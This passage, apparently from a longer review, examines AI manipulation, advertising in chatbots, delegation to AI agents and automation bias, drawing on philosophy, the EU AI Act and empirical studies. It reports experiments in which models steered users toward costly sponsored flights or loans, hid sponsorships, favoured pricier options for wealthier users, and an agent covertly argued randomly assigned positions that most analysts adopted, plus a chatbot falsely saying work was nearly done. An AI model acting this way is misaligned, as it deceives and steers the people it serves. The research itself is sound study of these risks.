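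Klenk proposes that manipulation is a kind of indifference. An influence is manipulative if it aims to have some effect and its means were not chosen to reveal reasons to the person. A machine can meet this definition without having intentions, because Klenk allows the aim to be a function. If the function of a "watch next" button is to keep people watching, and not to show them why the next video is worth their time, the button is manipulative.

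Both accounts count an advertisement as manipulative if it says a pill cures insomnia and its maker knows that it doesn't. But the maker might never have checked, and might have used the line because it sold more pills. Such a maker wants people to buy and doesn't care whether they believe anything false, so it is hard to find the intention that Noggle's account requires. Klenk's account still condemns the advertisement, because its maker was indifferent to whether it gave buyers a good reason. I think that is the right result. Klenk's account also allows for honest mistakes. If the maker had misread a clinical trial and wanted to tell people about it, the advertisement would be misleading but not manipulative.

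A recommender trained on viewing time divides the accounts more sharply. If its designers wanted only longer sessions, there is no trickery, whatever the recommender has learned to do. On Klenk's account it is manipulative, but this seems to hold even when a viewer loves every film it suggests, because its function is still to keep her watching. Klenk recognizes that generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by definition, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad ones. The same problem arises when people dress well for job interviews because it works, which Klenk agrees isn't manipulation. One could say that smart clothes reveal a reason to hire someone who makes an effort, but then an enjoyable film also reveals a reason to keep watching.

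The hardest case is an assistant that says only true things but argues for one side. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested an agent like this on experts, giving it a randomly assigned preference. Such one-sidedness counts as trickery only if somebody intends the user to conclude that there is nothing to say for the other side. Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. An assistant with that aim would have mentioned the drawbacks, so omitting them is evidence of manipulation. A barrister's closing speech would fail the same comparison, but jurors know that the barrister is partisan and also hear the other side. Users of a one-sided assistant often don't know that it is partisan and don't hear the other side.

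Klenk's account is the better guide to which systems need checking, while Noggle's is more helpful for deciding whom to blame. Whether a company *uses* people depends less on this dispute than one might expect. An owner who lets software pick the winning page uses people in the strict sense without having intended the method, as did the call centre that kept whichever sales script worked.

### The European ban

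The European Union's AI Act takes a position on intention too. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal techniques, which people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
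- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The provisional agreement, reproduced in Algolia's *AI Act*, already used the phrase "the objective to or the effect of", and the final law keeps both alternatives. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. This puts the law nearer to Klenk than to Noggle, although the word "purposefully" fits awkwardly with that reading. The owner of the self-optimising web page could admit the effect and still argue that nobody adopted a manipulative technique on purpose.

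The requirement of harm probably excludes more cases. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes significant harms as sufficiently important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. It adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Steering a saver into a fund with slightly higher fees for thirty years might qualify as significant harm, because the difference compounds, but steering someone to a sponsored novel would not. A provider that got a million people to overpay by €5 each would gain €5 million without seriously harming any one of them, though a regulator could point out that the Act also mentions harm to groups.

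Slow harm is also difficult to prevent. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harms that accumulate but doubts that it will prevent those that arise from long relationships with therapeutic chatbots. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook also argues that telling people they are talking to an AI is not enough, and cites evidence that doing so can deepen their trust.

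The manipulation ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, adding two prohibitions from December 2026 and bringing the total to ten. The compliance guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* puts the penalty for breaking any of them at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### Advertising in assistants

OpenAI has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what could go wrong if a company also asked the assistant to favour sponsors. They had 23 language models act as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from some airlines, chosen at random for each trial. The instructions encouraged but did not force the models to prioritise those airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost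 nearly twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude 4.5 Opus did well on this measure but badly on another, failing to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. When a predatory loan was relevant to a user's request, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored one in 71% of trials.

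These figures measure how readily a business could have used the models for this purpose. They do not show what any provider was doing to its customers, because the instructions came from the researchers, and the companies now have newer models. The large differences between models suggest that training can make a model harder to turn against its user, even when the model has no stake in the matter.

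On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to privileged users 64.1% of the time and to disadvantaged users 48.6% of the time. A similar gap appears even without a sponsor, so this one need not reflect a sales strategy. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 AI agents access to personal information such as users' emails and asked them to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Without being told to, eight systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users when the requests were identical, and some did so even when told to find the cheapest. Blocking financial information largely removed the difference. An expensive recommendation can therefore be a sign of steering without showing that a company is using anyone, and an investigator would also need to look at the provider's instructions, training and contracts.

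OpenAI says that advertisements will not affect ChatGPT's answers. According to the marketing firm Goodie, the advertisements appear below the answer, and OpenAI's head of advertising describes the principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control". If OpenAI keeps to this, the arrangement is much closer to a newspaper with advertisements on the page than to the hidden advisers in the experiments. Keeping advertisements separate from answers still leaves some conflicts of interest. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) points out that companies have a motive to profile users thoroughly so that advertisements work better, and people tell chatbots a great deal. A company that earns money from each advertisement also gains from longer conversations, even if sponsors have no influence on what the chatbot says.

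Providers can reasonably reply that people get a lot in return. *AI Financial Advice*, a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, had a representative sample of people write requests for financial advice and simulated the lifetime effects of following GPT-5.2's answers. The advice would have moved people towards diversified funds and larger savings buffers, much as economists recommend. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, found that AI advice generally moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them. The participants did not prefer more flattery, which is some evidence against the fear that competition will push companies to supply it. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot also did a lot of good when it was instructed to promote the better fund.

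Users can also leave, so a company that gives bad advice should lose customers to one that gives better advice. This argument is strong when people can tell the difference, such as when a booking assistant repeatedly misses cheap flights that their friends find, but weaker when they can't. Most of the people whom Sabour and colleagues' advisers misled were satisfied, and satisfied customers don't usually switch. When Salvi and colleagues told an assistant to hide its intent, fewer than one person in ten detected the promotion.

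Outside testers are better placed to notice because they can repeat one request a hundred times, changing the sponsor each time. Fabian Herweg, who co-wrote the fund study, told the University of Bayreuth (2026) that transparency about the use of AI is not enough. Herweg wants the law to require providers to keep their advice consistent with customers' interests, with monitoring and audits to check compliance.

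## Delegation and who makes the decision

A recruiter who approves a list of twenty applicants ranked by software has delegated, or handed over, the ranking part of the decision and kept the approval. The recruiter has the right to reject the list but may not really be choosing whom to interview, even if the vendor is honest and the software has no aims.

Many people seem to want this kind of arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults about everyday tasks that an AI agent could do for them. The respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional work, and less willing when they expected to lose the fulfilment of doing something themselves. Many wrote that they were happy for the agent to do most of a task as long as they kept some oversight or the final say.

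The value of having the final say depends on what a person knows when using it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make or approve a decision, from real authority, effective control over the choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give the example of a large company where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

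### When it pays to rubber-stamp

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look identical at first. At least one would be so bad for the boss that she would rather do nothing than pick blindly. Both can investigate, and each may learn what every project is worth or learn nothing. If the boss finds out, she picks the project that suits her best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts it because it is probably worth something to her. He then has real authority, although she could have overruled him.

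The same model can describe a person with an AI adviser. Let *e* be the probability that the adviser is informed about the options, and *a* the probability that the option it prefers also suits the user. The best option is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable recommendation is worth 0. She chooses how much effort *E* to put into checking, where *E* is also her probability of finding the best option herself, and the effort costs her *E*²/2. Her expected payoff is

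*E* + (1 − *E*)*ae* − *E*²/2.

The first term covers the cases in which she finds the answer. The second covers those in which she doesn't, but the adviser does and its recommendation suits her. A little more effort gains her 1 − *ae* per unit, because she replaces what she could have expected from the adviser with the best option. It costs her *E* per unit. She does best when the two are equal, so

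*E* = 1 − *ae*.

The adviser decides when it has found the answer and the user has not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, or *ae*². The results below are for a moderately informed and a well-informed adviser, with *a* = 0.9.

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| User decides | 55.0% | 14.5% |
| Adviser decides | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| Neither knows enough to choose | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| User ends up with an unsuitable option | 2.3% | 8.1% |
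| User's expected payoff, after the cost of checking | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The adviser's share rises from about 23% to 81%, although its knowledge less than doubles. A better-informed adviser more often has something to recommend and gives the user less reason to check.

She is right to check less. Her payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.87 because she saves effort and rarely ends up with nothing. If she kept checking as much as before, she would get only 0.78 from the better adviser. She does accept an unsuitable option more often, but preventing that would lower her overall payoff. Someone who lets a tool make most of their decisions may therefore be neither lazy nor confused.

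This depends on her knowing how well the adviser's preferences match her own. Suppose a provider on commission has lowered *a* to 0.5, but she still believes it is 0.9. She will keep checking 14.5% of the time, for a payoff of 0.54. If she knew, she would check about 53% of the time and get 0.61. She may not learn this from experience, since most people misled by the advisers in Sabour and colleagues' study found them helpful.

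Checking an AI tool's advice also has a smaller downside than checking a subordinate's. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate's research matters only when his boss doesn't overrule him, so he does less of it when she investigates a lot. This gives her a reason to investigate less. An AI tool doesn't do less work because its user is checking, so checking takes only the user's time. The tool's provider is more like the subordinate, who in the model prefers to withhold information that would make investigating easier if his interests differ enough from his boss's. Similarly, a vendor on commission has little reason to make its tool's ranking easy to check.

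The model may also understate how much the adviser controls. Its informed boss knows what every project is worth, but a recruiter who reads all twenty shortlisted applications still knows nothing about the other 380. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and concludes that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the right to sign off. The recruiter could regain some of this authority by also reading a random sample of twenty rejected applications, which would take about as long as reading the shortlist.

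Rubber-stamping works a little differently when an AI agent acts first and its user reviews the result. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement between people, in which a boss can reverse a decision afterwards, but reversing it does some harm, so the boss does it only when the loss from the decision is large. If an agent books a flight with a €60 cancellation fee, its user has no financial reason to cancel unless another flight would be more than €60 better. Below that difference, the agent has real authority over the choice of flight. If the agent has already sent an email, trying to undo it may do more harm than it could prevent.

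*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a practical test: human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Otherwise, approval may be only a formality. Explanations and confidence scores are not enough, because they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI systems. The recruiter passes part of this test because they can reject anyone on the list, but they probably cannot see why the other candidates were rejected. Courts have also begun to look beyond formal human approval, as the EU's highest court did in the SCHUFA case on credit scores.

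### An agent with randomly assigned preferences

According to Anthropic's research on Claude Code, its programming agent, people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. But decisions about how to do something can also determine what gets done.

Herdagdelen and colleagues tested this with 50 professional analysts who knew causal inference, the methods for working out cause and effect from data. Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), begins with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent "still make the decisions that matter".

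Each analyst advised a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which offered its members a voluntary advisory service. About 40% of them had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. The board had not said what it meant by productivity. Working with Claude Code for about an hour, the analyst had to produce an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. Getting there required four choices:

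- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs.
- **Method:** comparing how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed over the same period, known as difference-in-differences, or comparing the farms' levels of productivity with statistical adjustments.
- **Farms covered:** the farms that had enrolled, or the whole membership.
- **Weighting:** counting every farm equally, or giving more weight to those that produce more.

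A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. But *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, which was enough to put it on the other side of the board's threshold.

For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Another coin flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

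On the four analytical choices, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when their agent favoured the alternative. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the agreement can't be due to the agent and the analysts independently seeing the same merits in an option.

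Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, though a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate one.

More often, analysts may have had no opinion of their own. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first number mentioned in a discussion to pull later estimates towards it.

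The agent had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Its assigned side raised the probability of the matching recommendation by 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). If the agent had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Researchers conventionally require less than 5%, so the trial doesn't establish a direct effect on the recommendation.

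The indirect effect seems to have been larger. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues treat as exploratory, the coin-flip assignments for the four analytical choices predicted 82% of the recommendations on whether to extend or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This makes sense, because an analyst who estimates 6% can hardly advise a board with a threshold of 3–4% to discontinue the service. If the pattern holds up, people who delegate the work and keep the final say, as many of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted to, may be keeping the step that leaves them least to decide.

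### Whose recommendation it was

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences. Analysts who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

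Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called this classic subliminal manipulation, according to 新智元. "Subliminal" is the wrong word, because the agent made its arguments openly and the analysts could have asked for the other side. Repeating an argument also doesn't prove that someone is deceived about where a view came from. A person who accepts a good case for giving large farms more weight can honestly give it as their reason, whether they heard it from an agent or in a lecture. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

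The analysts couldn't know that the agent would have argued just as readily for the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way. Their explanations were probably sincere, but they were poor evidence of why this option was chosen. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

People also give incomplete accounts of other influences. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

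It is less clear that the analysts did anything wrong. Both options were defensible, so by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning the analysts had little to gain from long deliberation. They may also have gained a lot from the agent's help. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI, and six of their analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. This comparison is much weaker than the rest of the trial because the group was small and its members chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or care.

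The board has a better complaint, which is that it asked for a professional's judgement on questions with no single right answer and unknowingly got the result of four coin flips. It could have coped if it had known from the report that the conclusion depended on how productivity was measured. The board might then have chosen the measure itself, which was arguably its decision to make.

Ordinary agents aren't told to take a randomly chosen side, as the trial's agent was, but they are still likely to favor some options. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so many teams using one model would probably be steered toward the same choices. The 86% rate may also not apply generally, because the trial used one task with synthetic data and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Someone who had worked for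 farming cooperatives for a decade would probably have had firmer views on productivity. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the analyst's own view first or give the best case for each option. Users can do some of this themselves, for example by writing down which way they lean before prompting. Turner proposes a standing file of instructions that tells the agent to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. These suggestions are reasonable, but the trial didn't test any of them.

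### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to a decision made with a system's help. They call it causal responsibility, which is separate from blame and legal liability. If *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the system's output, the person's responsibility is

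H(*X*|*Y*) / H(*X*).

H(*X*), the entropy of *X*, is how uncertain an observer would be about the person's choice. If the person picks each of two options half the time, with no pattern, H(*X*) is one bit. H(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the system's output. The ratio H(*X*|*Y*)/H(*X*) is 0 if the output fully determines the choice and 1 if seeing the output doesn't reduce the observer's uncertainty.

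Suppose the system recommends each of two options equally often and the person follows it with probability *p* in either case. Then H(*X*) is 1, and the responsibility is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Someone who follows the system 86% of the time scores 0.19 + 0.40, or about 0.58. At 99% the score is about 0.08.

Douer and Meyer predicted how much responsibility people would take if they made the best possible use of a system. They tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments, in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predictions correlated strongly with both the responsibility people actually took and how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal, which means that a higher responsibility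 score can reflect a person making the decisions worse.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share of responsibility will be small whenever the system is far more capable than they are, even if their formal role is important. Their participants' feelings of responsibility roughly matched their behaviour, whereas Greenfields analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in the result as the other analysts. One possible reason is that people can distinguish their own judgement from an alert much more easily than from an argument they have read and accepted.

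The measure has two serious flaws. The first is that it counts randomness as the person's contribution. An analyst who ignored the agent and tossed a coin for every decision would score a perfect 1. Someone who overrides 14% of recommendations at random gets 0.58, the same score as someone who overrides exactly the 14% that were mistaken.

The second flaw is that it counts agreement as influence. Suppose a doctor and a program each diagnose a disease correctly 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and half the patients have the disease. Because both are usually right, they will agree about 98% of the time, and the doctor will score only 0.14, even if the doctor never sees the program's output.

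Assigning the system's preferences at random removes this second problem. A coin flip has no connection with the evidence or with what an analyst already thinks, so any agreement beyond 50% must come from the agent's influence. It doesn't remove the problem with noise, which makes 0.58 a generous figure for the Greenfields analysts. Suppose a share *s* of their choices simply followed the agent and the rest were what the analysts would have chosen anyway. The rest would match the agent's side half the time, so

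*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86,

which gives *s* = 0.72, the same as the 72-point gap in the trial. On this reading the analysts settled 28% of the choices themselves, not 58%. The calculation assumes that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, but it is closer to what most people would mean by a person's share.

Neither figure measures what a person would have done in other circumstances. A supervisor who checks every recommendation and finds nothing to correct scores 0, and so does one who approves everything without looking, although only the first would have stopped a bad recommendation.

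### What users lose and gain

Following an agent's advice on how to weight farms may not cost an analyst anything they care about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for cases in which relying on an assistant does. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that

1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. the person's value judgements are not authentically their own, or
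3. the person's actions don't fit their values.

One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above nature when that isn't what she values. Or she might know what she thinks but run out of time and submit a public comment, written by the assistant, that doesn't match her view.

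Under this definition, deferring to a tool is not harmful in itself. Children reasonably defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to hand authority to someone else. Losing a skill counts as harmful only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge what they value or act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, is no less able to go where they want.

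Sharma and colleagues used privacy-preserving automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next. The most common severe form, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in two thousand would still mean 50,000 such conversations a day.

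In one pattern, users had the assistant write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation. The assistant supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and users appeared to send each message with little or no change before coming back for the next. In another pattern, users addressed the assistant as "Master" or "guru" and asked permission for basic decisions. Some people later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

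Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Perhaps people like something at the time that is bad for them later, or perhaps some do want to defer to the AI. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear because the kinds of people who leave feedback may also have changed.

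These low rates are compatible with the 86% in the Greenfields trial because the two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues' method probably would not have flagged most of the analysts' conversations, since the agent told the analysts nothing false and few people have deep values about statistical weights. People can therefore hand a tool real authority over many small decisions without becoming disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense. But some small decisions add up to a large one, and the conversations where this happens may look just as ordinary.

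Many regular users say that AI tools give them more control over their lives. Researchers from Google and the consultancy Gemic studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The participants kept video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours each at home or at work. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, meaning that they felt more able to act on the world according to their own goals.

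Some of the gains were practical. One man photographed a part of a broken door that he couldn't name, and ChatGPT identified it. Koh, a parent in Singapore, had known nothing about support services for an autistic son, not even what to ask. With a chatbot's help, Koh felt able to judge how much expertise the clinicians had. Others said the tools helped them organise their thoughts, understand their feelings or deal with colleagues.

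People cared more about these benefits than about mistakes. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, partly because it had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot an adviser and a "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave a partner and get an abusive manager fired. People who doubted their own judgement deferred to AI more. Lila spent so long having ChatGPT revise her work emails that she berated herself for the wasted time, and she said she believed anything it wrote was much better than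 what she could write. Isaac, who already felt in control of his life, used AI often and noticed no change in his agency.

Beacock and colleagues caution that they deliberately chose early adopters who used AI every day, that they recorded what people felt, and that some of the gains may be illusory or temporary. Several participants shared this worry. One noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and made himself do it in his head. The Greenfields trial gives another reason for caution, because the analysts' sense of ownership was a poor guide to who had settled their choices.

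Still, Koh can question clinicians now and couldn't before, no matter who chose the questions. In the model with the better-informed adviser, the user gets much more of what she wants while making far fewer of the decisions. It would be true both that the adviser had made her more capable and that it was running more of her life. So AI tools can steer people while helping them achieve more, and evidence of one doesn't refute the other.

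### The whispering earring

Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring" (2012) describes an extreme case of delegation. A magic earring whispers advice to whoever wears it, and its first advice to every new wearer is to take it off. Its advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone, and nobody has ever regretted following it. Early on, it advises only on important decisions. As the wearer comes to rely on it, it also advises on when to go to bed and what to eat, and finally on individual muscle movements. Wearers lead happy and unusually successful lives, but after they die, the priests who prepare their bodies find that the higher parts of the brain have wasted away.

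The wearer has formal authority because she can remove the earring at any time, but that doesn't establish that she is in control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if an adviser is always informed (*e* = 1) and always suits the user (*a* = 1), she has no reason to check and puts in no effort. The adviser makes every decision, and she gets the highest payoff possible. Douer and Meyer's measure would give her a responsibility of 0, even though she gets what she wants, which is the reason many people want control.

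In the story, the wearer always takes good advice and also loses the ability to judge it. Suppose instead that her brain stays healthy and she can still tell good advice from bad. Like the supervisor who examines everything and finds nothing to correct, she changes no actual decision, but the outcome still depends on her because she would refuse the earring's advice if it turned bad. That seems enough to call her in control, just as a passenger who knows the city is in control of a taxi ride even if the driver always takes the right route. Once she can no longer judge the advice, she has lost this control, even if no decision has gone wrong.

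For some decisions, the standard for "better" advice isn't fixed in advance, so we can't conclude from the story's guarantee of better advice that the ability to judge it is useless to her. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about choices that change the person who makes them, such as choosing a way of life. Ullmann-Margalit called it "opting" when someone faces such a choice as their own, aware of the life they are giving up, and "drifting" when circumstances or inertia carry them into it. A person can drift into a happy life, because the distinction is about how someone enters a life and not how well it turns out.

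Ji worries that AI systems make drifting look like opting. A system might rank careers for a student and show a probability of success for each, which makes the future look more settled than it is. The student picks one and feels that they have chosen, but they may never have asked whether they wanted what the ranking measured. Working in that career may also change what they want. Similarly, a woman who takes up a trade on the earring's advice will probably come to love it and sincerely say that the advice was good, but she might have said the same if it had recommended a different trade.

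Ji's argument applies to a small number of very important decisions. It gives no reason to refuse good advice about flights or statistical weights. And even in choosing careers, people have always drifted because of parents, teachers and chance. An adviser that asked the student what mattered to them before ranking anything could leave them more able to choose than before.

The story also assumes that the tool's advice is better, which users of real tools have to find out. Most of the physicians whose assistant secretly steered them towards harmful decisions noticed nothing unusual about it. Someone who always follows a tool's advice has control over the tool only if they would act differently when the advice got worse, and they can't learn whether they would from a run of good advice.

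## Automation bias and justified reliance

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its reliability and the other available evidence justify. Researchers can't identify it from how often people follow the aid alone, because a person who always follows the advice may have a good aid or may be overlooking plain evidence that the advice is wrong. They also need to know how good the aid is and what else the person could have known.

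### Errors in the cockpit

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that announced events and recommended actions.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. Over 100 events, the aid gave no instruction at six and a wrong one at six others.

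Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Failing to notice a problem because the aid doesn't flag it is an error of omission. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), each of which the gauges or map contradicted. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is an error of commission. Only one student made no errors of commission, and 23% made all six.

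The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without the aid, because it helped them with the 88 ordinary events. The published paper's abstract mentions only that people without the aid did better at monitoring, which is true of the events where the aid failed.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. According to Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

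### Trust, complacency and deference

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, following research on human factors. The students in the flight simulator estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when 94% were. They trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted, yet they followed its instructions when the gauges showed that it was wrong. Asking people how much they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out whether they rely on it too much.

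Complacency is a general slackness in monitoring. It can cause errors of omission, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of students, who had the same gauges to watch and the same reasons to be bored. Errors of commission don't require complacency. A pilot might look carefully at a gauge, see that it contradicts the computer and decide that the computer is probably right.

Deference, or adopting an answer because the tool gave it, can be entirely justified. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) summarises two philosophical tests. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate only if deferring to it helps people act better on reasons they already have. For Linda Zagzebski, deference is rational only if the authority's judgement survives the person's own reflection. Someone who picks a medical chatbot for its friendly manner, and happens to get an excellent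 one, may pass Raz's test but fail Zagzebski's.

### When deference is right

Raz's test suggests a calculation. Suppose a person has to decide whether moles are cancerous and is right 80% of the time. An aid is right 95% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases the aid is right and the person is wrong, and in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% it is the other way round. When they disagree, the probability that the aid is right is therefore

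0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83.

If the person knows nothing else about the case, they should change their answer. With an aid that is right only 70% of the time, the figure is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37, and they should keep their original answer.

| Aid's accuracy | How often the two agree with no influence | How often the aid is right when they disagree | Person's accuracy if they always defer |
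|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 37% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 83% | 95% |

A person who always adopts the answer of the aid that is right 95% of the time will agree with it 100% of the time and make a quarter as many mistakes as before. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show bias. It doesn't show influence either, since the doctor and the program agreed only because both were usually right.

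The 80% is an average, and people know more about some cases than others. It helps to put the rule in terms of odds. If the person is right with probability *h* and the aid with probability *a*, the odds that the aid is right in a disagreement are

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*h* / (1 − *h*)].

For the better aid, this is 19 ÷ 4, or 4.75 to 1. But suppose the person has good grounds for being 99% sure about one mole. Their odds of being right are then 99 to 1, compared with the aid's 19 to 1, so the aid would be right in only about 16% of such disagreements. Relying on an aid well means deferring to it in most cases and overruling it in the few where the person knows better.

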